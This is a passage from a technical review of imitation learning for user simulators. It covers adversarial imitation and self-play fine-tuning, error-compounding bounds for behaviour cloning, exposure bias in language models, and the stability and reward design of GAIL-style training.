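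The equivalence also has limits that matter for imitation. It applies to a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new judgements of the policy's current behaviour. It also applies only to single replies, but a simulated user talking to an assistant gains new information by acting, because it sees how the assistant responds.

Swamy and colleagues say the same reasoning extends to learning from demonstrations, where the discriminator does the checking. If they are right, an adversarial method should have the largest advantage over cloning when demonstrations are scarce and the simulator differs from humans in simple ways, such as being too polite. The advantage should shrink once only subtle differences in frequency remain, because to detect those the discriminator must model the human distribution about as well as a good simulator does.

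### Demonstrations as winners

Several methods learn from comparisons but use demonstrations as their only human data. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips from their early policy with clips of the expert and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better, an approach they call closely related to GAIL. It improved results on the three games that needed the most exploration but worsened them on Breakout, where the expert never used the winning strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

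Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to language models. The model generates a reply to each prompt, and a DPO-style update then treats the demonstration as the preferred response and the model's reply as the rejected one. In each later round, the updated model is trained against new replies from the version before it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that this is a form of adversarial imitation. They start with the usual adversarial contest between reward and policy, and add a KL penalty that keeps each new policy π close to the previous one, π_k. The same algebra as in DPO then lets them write the reward as β log(π/π_k). The language model therefore serves as its own discriminator, scoring a reply highly if the new model assigns it a higher probability than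 the old model did.

If each round finds the best solution, the new policy is proportional to

π_k × (π_H/π_k)^(1/β),

where π_H is the policy that produced the demonstrations. At β = 1, a single round reaches π_H. At β = 2, the simulator that wrote detailed messages 50% of the time would do so 25% of the time after one round and 16% after two, on its way to the human 10%. Li and colleagues prove that for any β of at least 1, the forward KL from the demonstrations shrinks by at least a fraction 1/β each round. A smaller β overshoots. At β = 0.5, the share of detailed messages would drop to about 1% in the first round.

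SPIN puts no limit on the size of the reward, which makes training less stable. Li and colleagues' version, SPIF, pulls the reward for demonstrations towards a fixed positive value and the reward for the model's replies towards a fixed negative one. In theory, the best reward is then proportional to 2D − 1, where D is the output of the best discriminator.

They trained three models on 50,000 demonstrations from a public dataset of conversations, with three rounds of self-play. The table gives the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the two models tested on it:

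| | Before training | Cloning | SPIN | SPIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, four tests | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B, four tests | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, four tests | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 84.9 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.4 | 36.9 | 39.1 | 40.4 |

SPIN does no better than cloning on the four tests. Swamy and colleagues offer a possible reason. They prove that a simpler, linear version of SPIN makes the same updates as cloning on average, if the model writes fresh replies at every step. Lowering the probability of replies in proportion to how often the model gives them has no overall effect, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The version in the experiments isn't linear and refreshes its replies only once a round, so the proof doesn't cover it. SPIF beats cloning on all four tests, but only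 by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

In a longer run with Qwen3-4B, SPIF stopped improving after about three rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this to a limit set by the demonstrations. A policy trained on people's judgements can surpass the demonstrator, but methods like SPIF cannot.

In *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) also build the classifier from the policy, but train it to classify each reply separately instead of in pairs. They report that the method outperforms cloning and SPIN, and that it outperforms DPO with preference labels on some mathematics, reasoning and coding tests. They derive the method from reverse KL, which suits an assistant better than a simulator meant to represent the whole range of users.

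None of these experiments tested how closely a model resembles people. In one respect, though, the approach suits simulators better than assistants. Li and colleagues worry that a demonstration may be worse than the model's own reply, so that labelling it the winner teaches the model to prefer the worse reply. This problem doesn't arise for a simulator, because it should copy what people write, even a message as unhelpful as "still broken".

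But self-play fine-tuning lacks an important part of GAIL, which is training on situations that the model's own earlier actions led to. It treats each reply as a single action and takes its prompts from the dataset. A simulator trained this way would always practise its next message in a conversation that real users had, even if its own earlier messages would have made the conversation strange.

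## Do a cloned policy's errors compound, and does a discriminator prevent it?

A simulator trained only on real users' conversations gets no practice at recovering from its own odd messages, so its errors can compound. Researchers have disagreed since 2010 about how much damage this does, and how much a discriminator can help depends on the answer.

### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the gap between a cloned policy's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. If the task has T steps and each carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

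Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the policy never finds its way back, it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing over t gives a loss of at most εT², and the loss can never exceed T. If each mistake instead cost one unit and the policy then carried on normally, the loss would be about εT. With an error rate of 1%:

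| Steps | Chance of no mistake | Expected loss if the first mistake is fatal | Quadratic bound εT² | Linear bound εT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.53 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 100 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 402 | 2,500 | 5 |

The quadratic bound equals the largest possible loss at 100 steps and exceeds it after that, so it no longer limits the loss. The expected loss still grows steeply, and is 70 times as large at 100 steps as at 10.

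Most mistakes are recoverable. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) prove a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert could recover within a few steps, as a driver can after drifting slightly in the lane, u is small and the bound is roughly linear in T. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

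However, ε in this bound is the error rate in the states the *learner* visits. To keep that rate low, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, which runs the current policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Chat logs alone aren't enough for DAgger, because it needs an expert to respond to the states the policy reaches.

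Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for environments with |S| states and N demonstrations, no method that starts without knowing the dynamics can guarantee an expected loss below about |S|T²/N, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. Cloning already achieves this bound when the expert is deterministic, so querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that cloning makes no mistakes after a single demonstration on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth. That example shows how much loss an error rate of ε can cause, but not that cloning would have that error rate.

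### Counting whole trajectories instead of steps

Foster and colleagues built their 2024 reply on this gap between the error rate and the amount of data. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution of trajectories P and the learner's Q:

D_H(P,Q) = ½ Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where the sum runs over trajectories τ. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no trajectory in common. The argument has two steps, which Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate compactly.

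1. Because the dynamics cancel from the trajectory likelihood, minimising the cloning loss is the same as fitting the whole trajectory distribution by maximum likelihood. Standard statistics then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, a distance of at most about log(|Π|/δ)/N, where |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. The number of steps does not appear.
2. If every trajectory has a total reward between 0 and R and the expert is deterministic, the learner's expected loss of reward is at most a constant times R × D_H.

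The second step is easiest to see when the environment is deterministic too, so that the expert always produces the same trajectory. If the clone departs from it with probability p, then D_H = 1 − √(1−p), which is at least p/2. So p is at most 2D_H, and a departure can lose at most R. Mistakes after the first don't increase this maximum loss, because R is already the entire reward.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound. A demonstration of 1,000 steps contains ten times as many recorded actions as one of 100, so if the same rule applies at every step, the error rate per step falls roughly as 1/T. Substituting ε = c/T into εT² gives cT, and when each step is worth up to 1, the maximum total reward is T. Cloning therefore loses the same *fraction* of the available reward however long the task is. If R is fixed, as when a program earns 1 for solving a maths problem and 0 otherwise, the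 loss doesn't grow with T.

It is also compatible with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound. Their learner may need a separate rule for each step. With |A| actions, that gives |A|^(|S|T) deterministic policies, so log |Π| is |S|T log |A|. One factor of T in the bound therefore comes from the reward at stake, and the other comes from log |Π|, which measures how much there is to learn.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and the Atari game BeamRider. They scaled the reward so that its total did not depend on the task's length. As tasks got longer, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. These results fit the theory well, but human demonstrators satisfy its conditions less closely than game-playing programs do.

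### When the expert is a person

People vary, so the expert is stochastic and the bound becomes R√D_H + R × D_H, up to a constant. The square root makes a large difference. Suppose half of users rephrase after a bad answer and a clone does so 55% of the time. The Hellinger distance is only 0.00125, but if rephrasing earns a reward of 1, the average reward changes by 0.05. With a deterministic expert, a distance that small could lower the average reward by at most 0.0025.

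The reason is that a clone's return can differ from a varied expert's even if the clone only does things the expert would do, because it can do them at the wrong rates. Estimating those rates precisely takes a lot of data. A share of 50% estimated from 400 users has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 1,600 users.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for stochastic experts in environments small enough to list every state, the expected loss shrinks roughly as 1/N. Their learner copies the observed proportions of actions in each state. Averaged over possible datasets, overestimates and underestimates of these proportions cancel, so only states missing from the data contribute to the expected loss. This average is of little use to a developer who has one dataset and wants to know how often users complain.

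The theory also assumes that the model is *realisable*, meaning that the expert's policy is exactly one of the policies Π that the model could learn. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* objects that the guarantee is meaningful only if log |Π| is small and Π contains the demonstrator's policy, which requires strong assumptions about how particular people behave. This is a serious objection for user simulators. If each of UserLM's 8 billion parameters can take 65,536 values, log |Π| is about 89 billion, and UserLM was trained on 343,951 conversations. The resulting bound is about 260,000, on a distance that can't exceed 1. This doesn't show that cloning fails, because large networks generalise far better than their parameter counts suggest, but it does mean that the evidence for a particular simulator has to come from tests.

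Sriraman and colleagues relax another assumption, that the demonstrations show the behaviour the learner should have. In their model, each recorded action comes from a good expert with probability 1 − η and from noise otherwise, and the learner aims to do as well as the good expert. Cloning can then need about (1−η)^(−(T+2)) times as much data. At 5% noise, that factor is 187 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200. If the learner instead asks the noisy expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only with T².

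The tests used language models learning from a teacher model. One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% of the teacher's steps corrupted. The other was to solve GSM8K maths problems, with a teacher sampling at a very high level of randomness. Training on the student's own attempts, scored by the teacher, clearly beat cloning on both tasks. With a clean teacher, the two methods performed about equally well.

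This is a strong argument against simply cloning an assistant from flawed text. A user simulator is meant to imitate the noisy person, so the argument has little bearing on it and the ordinary bound applies.

### Why matching occupancies gives a linear bound

If the occupancy measure ρ is scaled to sum to 1, a policy's expected return is Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) / (1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, two policies' returns differ by at most 1/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between their occupancy measures (half the sum of the absolute differences). The factor 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. It appears in the bound because errors add up over the steps, and it appears only once because ρ already includes every state that the policy's mistakes lead to.

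Cloning controls the difference in actions only on human states. An error there shifts which states the policy visits later, by an amount that can itself grow with the horizon, and this brings in the second factor. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives both bounds for rewards between 0 and 1:

- Cloning: √(ε/2) × [1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)²], where ε is the average KL divergence between the expert's and the policy's actions
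- GAIL: √(2ε) / (1−γ), where ε is half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, as defined earlier

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0002, the bound for cloning is 100, which is the largest loss possible, and the bound for GAIL is 2.

The comparison overstates GAIL's advantage, because the two values of ε measure different things. A policy that drifts has an occupancy measure far from the human one, so GAIL's ε is small only if training has removed the drift, and the bound assumes that it has. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove a similar pair of bounds and state that these do not show that GAIL is better overall.

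Their second theorem covers what happens with finite data and a neural network as the discriminator. The loss is at most the effective horizon times a coefficient times the sum of three errors:

- how far the best policy the model can represent is from the demonstrations
- the estimation error, which grows with the flexibility of the discriminator and shrinks with more data
- how far training stops short of the best policy

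The coefficient measures how hard it is to build the true reward out of functions the discriminator can represent. A very flexible discriminator can fit chance patterns in a small dataset, while one that is too simple can miss important differences between policies. In the extreme case, a discriminator that gives every input the same score can't distinguish any two policies.

Xu and colleagues tested this with three expert trajectories on each of three simulated movement tasks. Cloning fell behind GAIL as they lengthened the effective horizon, but it was competitive when given many demonstrations. A moderate limit on how sharply the discriminator's output could change worked better than a strict limit or no limit.

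For an assistant developer, the simulated user is the environment, used to estimate how the assistant would do with real people. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues bound the error in such an estimate by two terms. The first depends on how well the learned environment matches the data, and it is quadratic in the effective horizon with cloning but linear with GAIL. The second depends on how much the policy under test differs from the one that collected the data, and it is quadratic with both methods.

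A discriminator may reduce the simulator's own drift, but it gives no protection when the new assistant behaves very differently from the one in the logs. In experiments with 20 trajectories of data, GAIL's environments gave more accurate estimates on all three tasks. But the experiments only evaluated the policy that had collected the data, so they didn't test how well the environments work for a different policy.

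### Learning from very few demonstrations

None of this explains why adversarial methods sometimes work with a single demonstration. Estimating an occupancy measure takes a lot of data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* that the usual bounds exceed the maximum possible loss until there are more demonstrations than state-action pairs.

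Their explanation is that later steps carry information about earlier ones. Suppose a walking robot reaches a position that no demonstration contains, where one action keeps it upright and the other makes it fall. A clone has to guess, but an adversarial learner can try both. The first action returns it to positions the expert visited, and the second leaves it on the ground, where the expert never was. To match the expert's later states, the learner therefore has to choose the first action.

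For tasks like this, where a wrong action leads to a bad state with no way out, they prove that a method minimising total variation distance loses at most about min(1, √(|S|/N)), however long the task is. These tasks are the worst case for cloning but a favourable one for a discriminator.

This help disappears when actions don't affect which states come next. Each step is then a separate problem, later states contain no information about earlier mistakes, and the loss can grow linearly with the horizon. Conversations fall between the two cases. A simulator that answers its own question may end up in an exchange unlike any in the logs, which a discriminator can detect. But an assistant often replies in much the same way to a typical message and a slightly too polite one, so the later conversation reveals little about the mistake.

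### What interaction buys

The adversarial learner in that example has to be able to try both actions. Rajaraman and colleagues show that such access helps. If the learner knows the dynamics exactly and the expert is deterministic, the guaranteed loss can fall from about |S|T²/N to |S|T^(3/2)/N, a tenfold improvement at 100 steps. Their method copies the expert wherever there is data and matches the distribution of behaviour elsewhere. Letting the learner query the expert gave no such improvement in the worst case.

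A real learner has to discover the dynamics by acting. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, compare how much data different methods need to bring their error down to ε. Leaving out the horizon, the complexity of the model and other factors, the rates for general model classes are:

| Method | Demonstrator | Demonstrations | Episodes of interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
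| Cloning | Deterministic | 1/ε | None |
| Cloning | Any | 1/ε² | None |
| Two earlier adversarial algorithms, OPT-AIL and MB-AIL | Any | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Zhou and colleagues' algorithm | Any | 1/ε | 1/ε |

In the worst case, then, the number of demonstrations the earlier adversarial algorithms need grows at the same rate as for cloning, and they also need to interact with the environment. MB-AIL, from *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), learns a model of the environment. Its guarantees do not worsen as the horizon grows, and they improve in easier cases, where outcomes vary less.

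Zhou and colleagues get the faster rate by penalising both large rewards and departures from a reference policy, which could be a cloned one. However, their ε measures error on an objective that includes both penalties, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. They are careful about this, and they accept that because cloning can succeed, they can't claim that interaction is necessary in general.

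### Mistakes the model cannot avoid

Interaction has a clearer advantage when no policy the model can learn matches the expert. A robot may lack the demonstrator's eyesight, or a small language model may be unable to imitate every kind of user. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that such a learner has to make some mistakes and needs to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious.

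A small simulator might be able to learn either how users format error messages or how they respond to a clarifying question, but not both. If the two situations are equally common and equally hard to predict, getting either wrong adds the same amount to the cloning loss. But a formatting error affects only one message, while a bad response to the question can make the next ten wrong too. The occupancy measure includes those ten messages, so a method that matches it would learn how users respond to the question.

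More data of the same kind wouldn't help the clone here, because the loss penalizes the two errors equally no matter how many conversations it averages over.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument also weakens when actions are continuous. A clone that steers a thousandth of a degree away from a deterministic expert never reproduces the expert's exact trajectory. The Hellinger distance between the two is then 1, so the bound is useless even if the difference is harmless.

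Whether a small deviation is harmless depends on the stability of the system. If the dynamics double any deviation at each step, an error of one millimetre grows to about a metre after ten steps. If they halve it, a new one-millimetre error at every step never adds up to more than two millimetres. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that even when a clone's prediction error is low, its performance loss can grow as 2^T, which is much faster than quadratic growth. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) examines the common practice of rounding actions to a fixed set of values so that a model can predict them like tokens. Rounding makes some deviation inevitable, and without enough stability the error can grow without limit.

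Like adversarial training, action chunking reduces compounding errors, but it needs no discriminator or interaction during training. The robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. The 2026 analysis finds that a policy that decides at every step, but from an older state, gets exactly the same benefit, so the benefit doesn't depend on making fewer decisions. Presumably a policy using an older state can't react badly to a deviation it has only just caused.

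### Language models and exposure bias

A language model's reply grows by one token at a time, so the dynamics are known and the actions are discrete, which removes two of the difficulties above. *Exposure bias* remains. In training, the model predicts each token after text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If a simulated user slips into an assistant's tone in one sentence, the model then continues from that sentence, and the tone may persist.

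Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether methods that take later tokens into account do better than cloning. They start by splitting the divergence between occupancy measures into two parts:

KL(ρ_H(s,a) ‖ ρ_π(s,a)) = KL(ρ_H(s) ‖ ρ_π(s)) + E[KL(π_H(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))],

where the expectation is over states in the human data. (They call this reverse KL, but it averages over human behaviour, which makes it forward KL in the terms used here.) The second part is the cloning loss minus a constant. The first compares the partial texts that people and the model arrive at. A model that predicted every token perfectly would make both zero, so the extra part matters only for imperfect models.

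One of their methods was GAIL. The other was IQLearn, which removes the discriminator and expresses the reward through the policy and a value function V. In their version the loss for each recorded token is

−log π(a|s) + λ [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]².

The first term is ordinary cloning. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the policy and V, using the same relation between action probabilities and values as AIRL. The penalty keeps this reward small. V comes from the network's raw scores for the possible next tokens. In cloning, adding the same number to all these scores changes nothing, so their overall level is arbitrary. The penalty ties the level at each token to the level at the next, which lets information about later tokens affect earlier ones. Setting λ to zero leaves only cloning. Training needs only the demonstrations, not text generated by the model.

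They trained T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and news summarisation, and a small PaLM 2 model on maths, summarisation and translation. They measured diversity by how much a model's outputs overlapped with one another.

IQLearn brought small gains in quality on every task, most clearly in maths, and larger gains in diversity. Rewarding randomness directly during cloning was a poor substitute because it sharply reduced accuracy. GAIL also improved on cloning for T5, but only when training started from a cloned model, and it was very hard to keep stable on PaLM 2. On the smallest T5, an IQLearn update took 196 milliseconds, slightly more than the 189 for cloning and far less than the 451 for GAIL. GAIL also has to generate new text for each batch, which took about another 443 milliseconds.

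It is less clear that the gains came from fixing exposure bias. The main version of IQLearn never trains on its own text, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. When Wulfmeier and colleagues added such text, diversity rose considerably but accuracy hardly changed. Less overfitting is another plausible explanation, since on small subsets of the news data, cloned models got worse as training went on and IQLearn models did not. However, the gains were larger for tasks with longer outputs, as expected if they came from reducing compounding errors.

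Training on the model's own text did make the implied reward more informative. Its rank correlation with the standard quality score was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths. For cloning, all three correlations were close to zero.

Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that a language model gains little from training on its own text because it can't take back what it has written. They illustrate this with a simple corridor in which 10% of moves go wrong. When the agent could return to the corridor after a wrong move, training on its own behaviour raised the success rate by over 11%. When it couldn't return, the difference was within the margin of error. They mention SequenceMatch, an earlier method that makes recovery possible by giving the model a token that deletes the previous one.

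A conversation offers more chances to recover than a single reply. A user can write "sorry, I meant the other file", and the assistant's answer can make the conversation resemble the simulator's training data again. A conversation can also drift in more ways, since the simulator can't predict what the assistant will write. The corridor result is therefore weak evidence about user simulators that talk to an assistant for several turns.

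### When cloning is enough

Cloning should be enough when demonstrations are plentiful, actions are discrete, the model can match the people it copies, and the goal is to reproduce their recorded behaviour. Short tasks and recoverable mistakes also make it safer. A large simulator trained on hundreds of thousands of short chats nearly meets these conditions, provided it talks to an assistant much like the one in the logs.

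A discriminator helps more when demonstrations are scarce and a mistake has visible consequences later, or when the model is too limited to copy everything and training must favour some errors over others. Adversarial training also needs an environment in which the policy can act, a discriminator that is neither too simple nor too flexible, and optimisation that reaches a good match. The bounds assume the last condition, but GAIL's trouble with PaLM 2 shows that it can fail.

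## How unstable adversarial training is, and what stabilises it

In adversarial training, the policy and the discriminator learn from each other's output, so a fault in one spoils the training of the other. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists three ways this kind of training fails: it can diverge, circle the solution without settling, or suffer mode collapse, where the model produces only a few kinds of output.

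### A reward that keeps moving

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a fixed reward, but in GAIL every policy update leaves the discriminator out of date. Suppose half of users rephrase after a bad answer and half paste the error, while the simulator rephrases 90% of the time. The best discriminator assigns D = 0.83 to pasting and 0.36 to rephrasing. If the next update is too large and the simulator now pastes 90% of the time, the two values swap, and the update after that can return the simulator to mostly rephrasing.

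Smaller steps reduce the instability but don't eliminate it. In a simple two-player game, one player chooses x to make xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The only solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral away from the solution, and their distance from it grows by 0.5% per step, doubling about every 140 steps. Halving the step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

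Penalties can pull the players towards the solution. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* uses a KL penalty, which guarantees that its game has a single solution. The xy game also has a single solution, so uniqueness can't be enough to make the players converge, and the curvature that the penalty adds presumably matters too. Li and colleagues prove that self-play fine-tuning converges, but their proof concerns the average of the policies from all rounds. In the example above, the average of the two bad simulators rephrases exactly half the time.

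Freezing the discriminator would stop the reward from moving, at the price of letting the policy exploit whatever errors the discriminator has.

### A discriminator that is too good

Early in training, human and model behaviour are easy to tell apart, so D is close to 0 for everything the policy does. Say one reply has a D of 0.01 and a much worse one has 0.001. GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) is 0.010 for the first and 0.001 for the second, a difference that noise can easily hide. *PDM* describes this problem in legged robots, where an overconfident discriminator saturates early and its rewards become less informative. With log D as the reward, the two replies' rewards differ by 2.3, but this helps only if the discriminator can rank bad replies with some accuracy.

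A discriminator accuracy near 50% doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the table game Klask, GAIL trained smoothly, with a discriminator accuracy of 55–60% and a loss of about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that guessing would give. But the policy played badly. When the researchers probed the discriminator, they found it had learned that experts keep their peg close to the ball, which is true but isn't enough to play well. Its input was one frame at a time, so it could not evaluate how a player moved over several frames.

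A flexible discriminator can also memorise the demonstrations when there are few of them. It could give a D of 1 to the 200 or so pairs in GAIL's smallest HalfCheetah experiment and a D of 0 to everything else, including new behaviour from the same expert. Regularisation makes memorisation harder. A gradient penalty, for example, discourages sharp changes in output between similar inputs.

Policy gradients also add noise. A text discriminator usually gives a whole reply one score. If a single phrase reveals that a 50-token reply is machine-written, the update lowers the probability of all 50 tokens, and it takes many more samples to identify which tokens caused the low score. Wu, Li and Yu (2020) point out in *TextGAIL* that a changing discriminator makes these gradients even noisier.

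### Paying a policy to stay or to leave

Some training runs look successful for the wrong reason. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the usual reward formulas favour long or short episodes whatever the demonstrations contain. This happens because most implementations give zero reward once an episode has ended, so positive rewards encourage the policy to prolong the episode and negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early.

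Here are three simulated conversations, with the total reward each earns if γ = 1 and D is the same for every message:

| Conversation | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 messages, as human as real ones (D = 0.5) | 6.9 | −6.9 | 0 |
| 20 less convincing messages (D = 0.3) | 7.1 | −24.1 | −16.9 |
| 1 unconvincing message (D = 0.1) | 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

Under GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), every extra message adds to the total, so the long, less convincing conversation scores highest. Under log D, every message subtracts from the total, so the best choice is to send one bad message and leave. The log-ratio, which AIRL uses, can be positive or negative, and under it the realistic conversation scores highest. But early in training, when every message might have a D of 0.1, the log-ratio also favours leaving, because ten such messages would total −22 and one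 would total −2.2.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a policy could do with only a positive reward. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, so it carried no information about the demonstrations. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than cloning. Some of GAIL's success on tasks like this may therefore come from a built-in bonus for staying upright. Such a bonus can't explain GAIL's result on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

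The bias does harm when the task is to finish quickly. GAIL's reward failed completely on a task where a robot arm reaches for a block, even with 600 human demonstrations.

The remedy is to treat "finished" as a permanent state, as the theory of occupancy measures already does, and let the discriminator score it. If a simulator's conversations are too long, it spends less time in the finished state than people do. The discriminator's output D for that state then rises above 0.5, which rewards finishing. When the lengths match, every step receives the same reward before and after the end, so the simulator gains nothing by continuing or stopping. With this change, the policy quickly learned the robot-arm task.

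The same work reused old experience in training, which cut the interaction needed by a factor of about 10. Its discriminator compares demonstrations with behaviour from all past policies, which is not quite what the theory requires.

### Half a million training runs

Papers on adversarial imitation usually change several details at once, which makes it hard to tell which changes helped. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. They drew most settings at random, so a choice had to work in many combinations to score well.

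Their results confirm the length bias. Without the finished state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives on tasks with variable episode lengths, and with it the advantage disappeared. Other findings concern details that papers often leave out:

- Rescaling the inputs to a standard range often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm. It could help a lot or hurt a lot, depending on the task.
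- Without regularisation inside the network, the discriminator learned best at a rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.
- Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, was the best regulariser overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from ordinary supervised learning, came close. The four easiest tasks hardly needed any.
- Starting from a cloned policy gained little. The policy got worse almost at once, because the discriminator and the network that estimates future rewards both started from random settings.

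The reward that corresponds to forward KL did much worse than the others. It is −l × e^l, where l is the log-ratio log D − log(1 − D), and it never rises above 0.37 but falls to −60 at l = 3. This is a problem for user simulators, because the divergence that best covers the whole range of users is also the hardest to train adversarially.

Most of the demonstrations came from trained agents, but Orsini and colleagues also had recordings of people for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand. With human data, the best settings had smaller discriminators, slower learning and more regularisation. The AIRL reward worked best for the agents' demonstrations and −log(1 − D) for the human ones. The discriminator even did better without the human actions as input.

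They suggest several reasons. People pause to think, and their demonstrations varied in length while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite under such a mismatch, but reverse KL does not. They conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human data. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and the scores measure success at the task, not resemblance to people. But the warning applies to much of the evidence for GAIL, including its original experiments, because it came from artificial demonstrations.

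### Searching for a better reward function

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separate two steps that earlier work tended to treat together. In *density-ratio estimation*, the discriminator estimates l, the logarithm of the ratio between how often people do something and how often the policy does it. *Reward assignment* then turns l into a reward, which can be done in many ways. Most work on stability had focused on improving the first step, so they looked for a better way to do the second.

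Their search, which they presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, started from four known reward functions. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of functions with their scores and wrote new ones as short pieces of code. The researchers trained a policy with each candidate and measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the demonstrations, which is the effort needed to move one distribution onto the other. The best candidates went into the next round. The search tried 200 functions in three hours on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, and the winner was

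r = 0.5 × σ(l) × [tanh(l) + 1].

This simplifies to σ(l) × σ(2l), a product of two S-shaped curves. Compared with GAIL's reward:

| l | D | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.313 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.313 | 0.644 |

Chirra and colleagues found that values of l around −2 are typical of nearly random behaviour, and that much of what a policy does in training falls between −1 and 0. GAIL's reward for random behaviour is 18% of its reward for a perfect match, compared with under 1% for the discovered function. The discovered function therefore gives almost no reward for the worst behaviour but still distinguishes mediocre behaviour from good. It also never exceeds 1, so a few extreme values can't dominate an update. In a test of this explanation, each of the two curves alone did worse than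 their product.

On the game used for the search, the new function brought the policy 20% closer to the demonstrations than GAIL did and raised its score by 12.5%. It also beat the older functions on two other simplified Atari games. On a set of simulated robot tasks, it beat them by most measures, though AIRL had a slightly higher median. The new function did better than GAIL with three of the five regularisation options, but GAIL did better with an entropy bonus or no regularisation.

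Some of the gain over AIRL may be length bias, because the new reward is always positive and episodes in the games could vary in length. GAIL's reward is also positive, so the comparison with GAIL is fairer. The new reward function matches no standard divergence, so it has no theoretical guarantee. The demonstrations came from trained agents. Policies trained with the new reward also varied their actions less, which Chirra and colleagues count as a sign of a clear training signal. Less variation is welcome in a game but may be a drawback in a simulator that has to represent many kinds of user.

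### Doing without the second player

Another response is to remove the contest. IQ-Learn, which Wulfmeier and colleagues applied to language models, comes from Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*. It trains a single function, the expected total Q(s,a) that appeared in the derivation of AIRL. Q determines V, the policy exp(Q − V) and the implied reward

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

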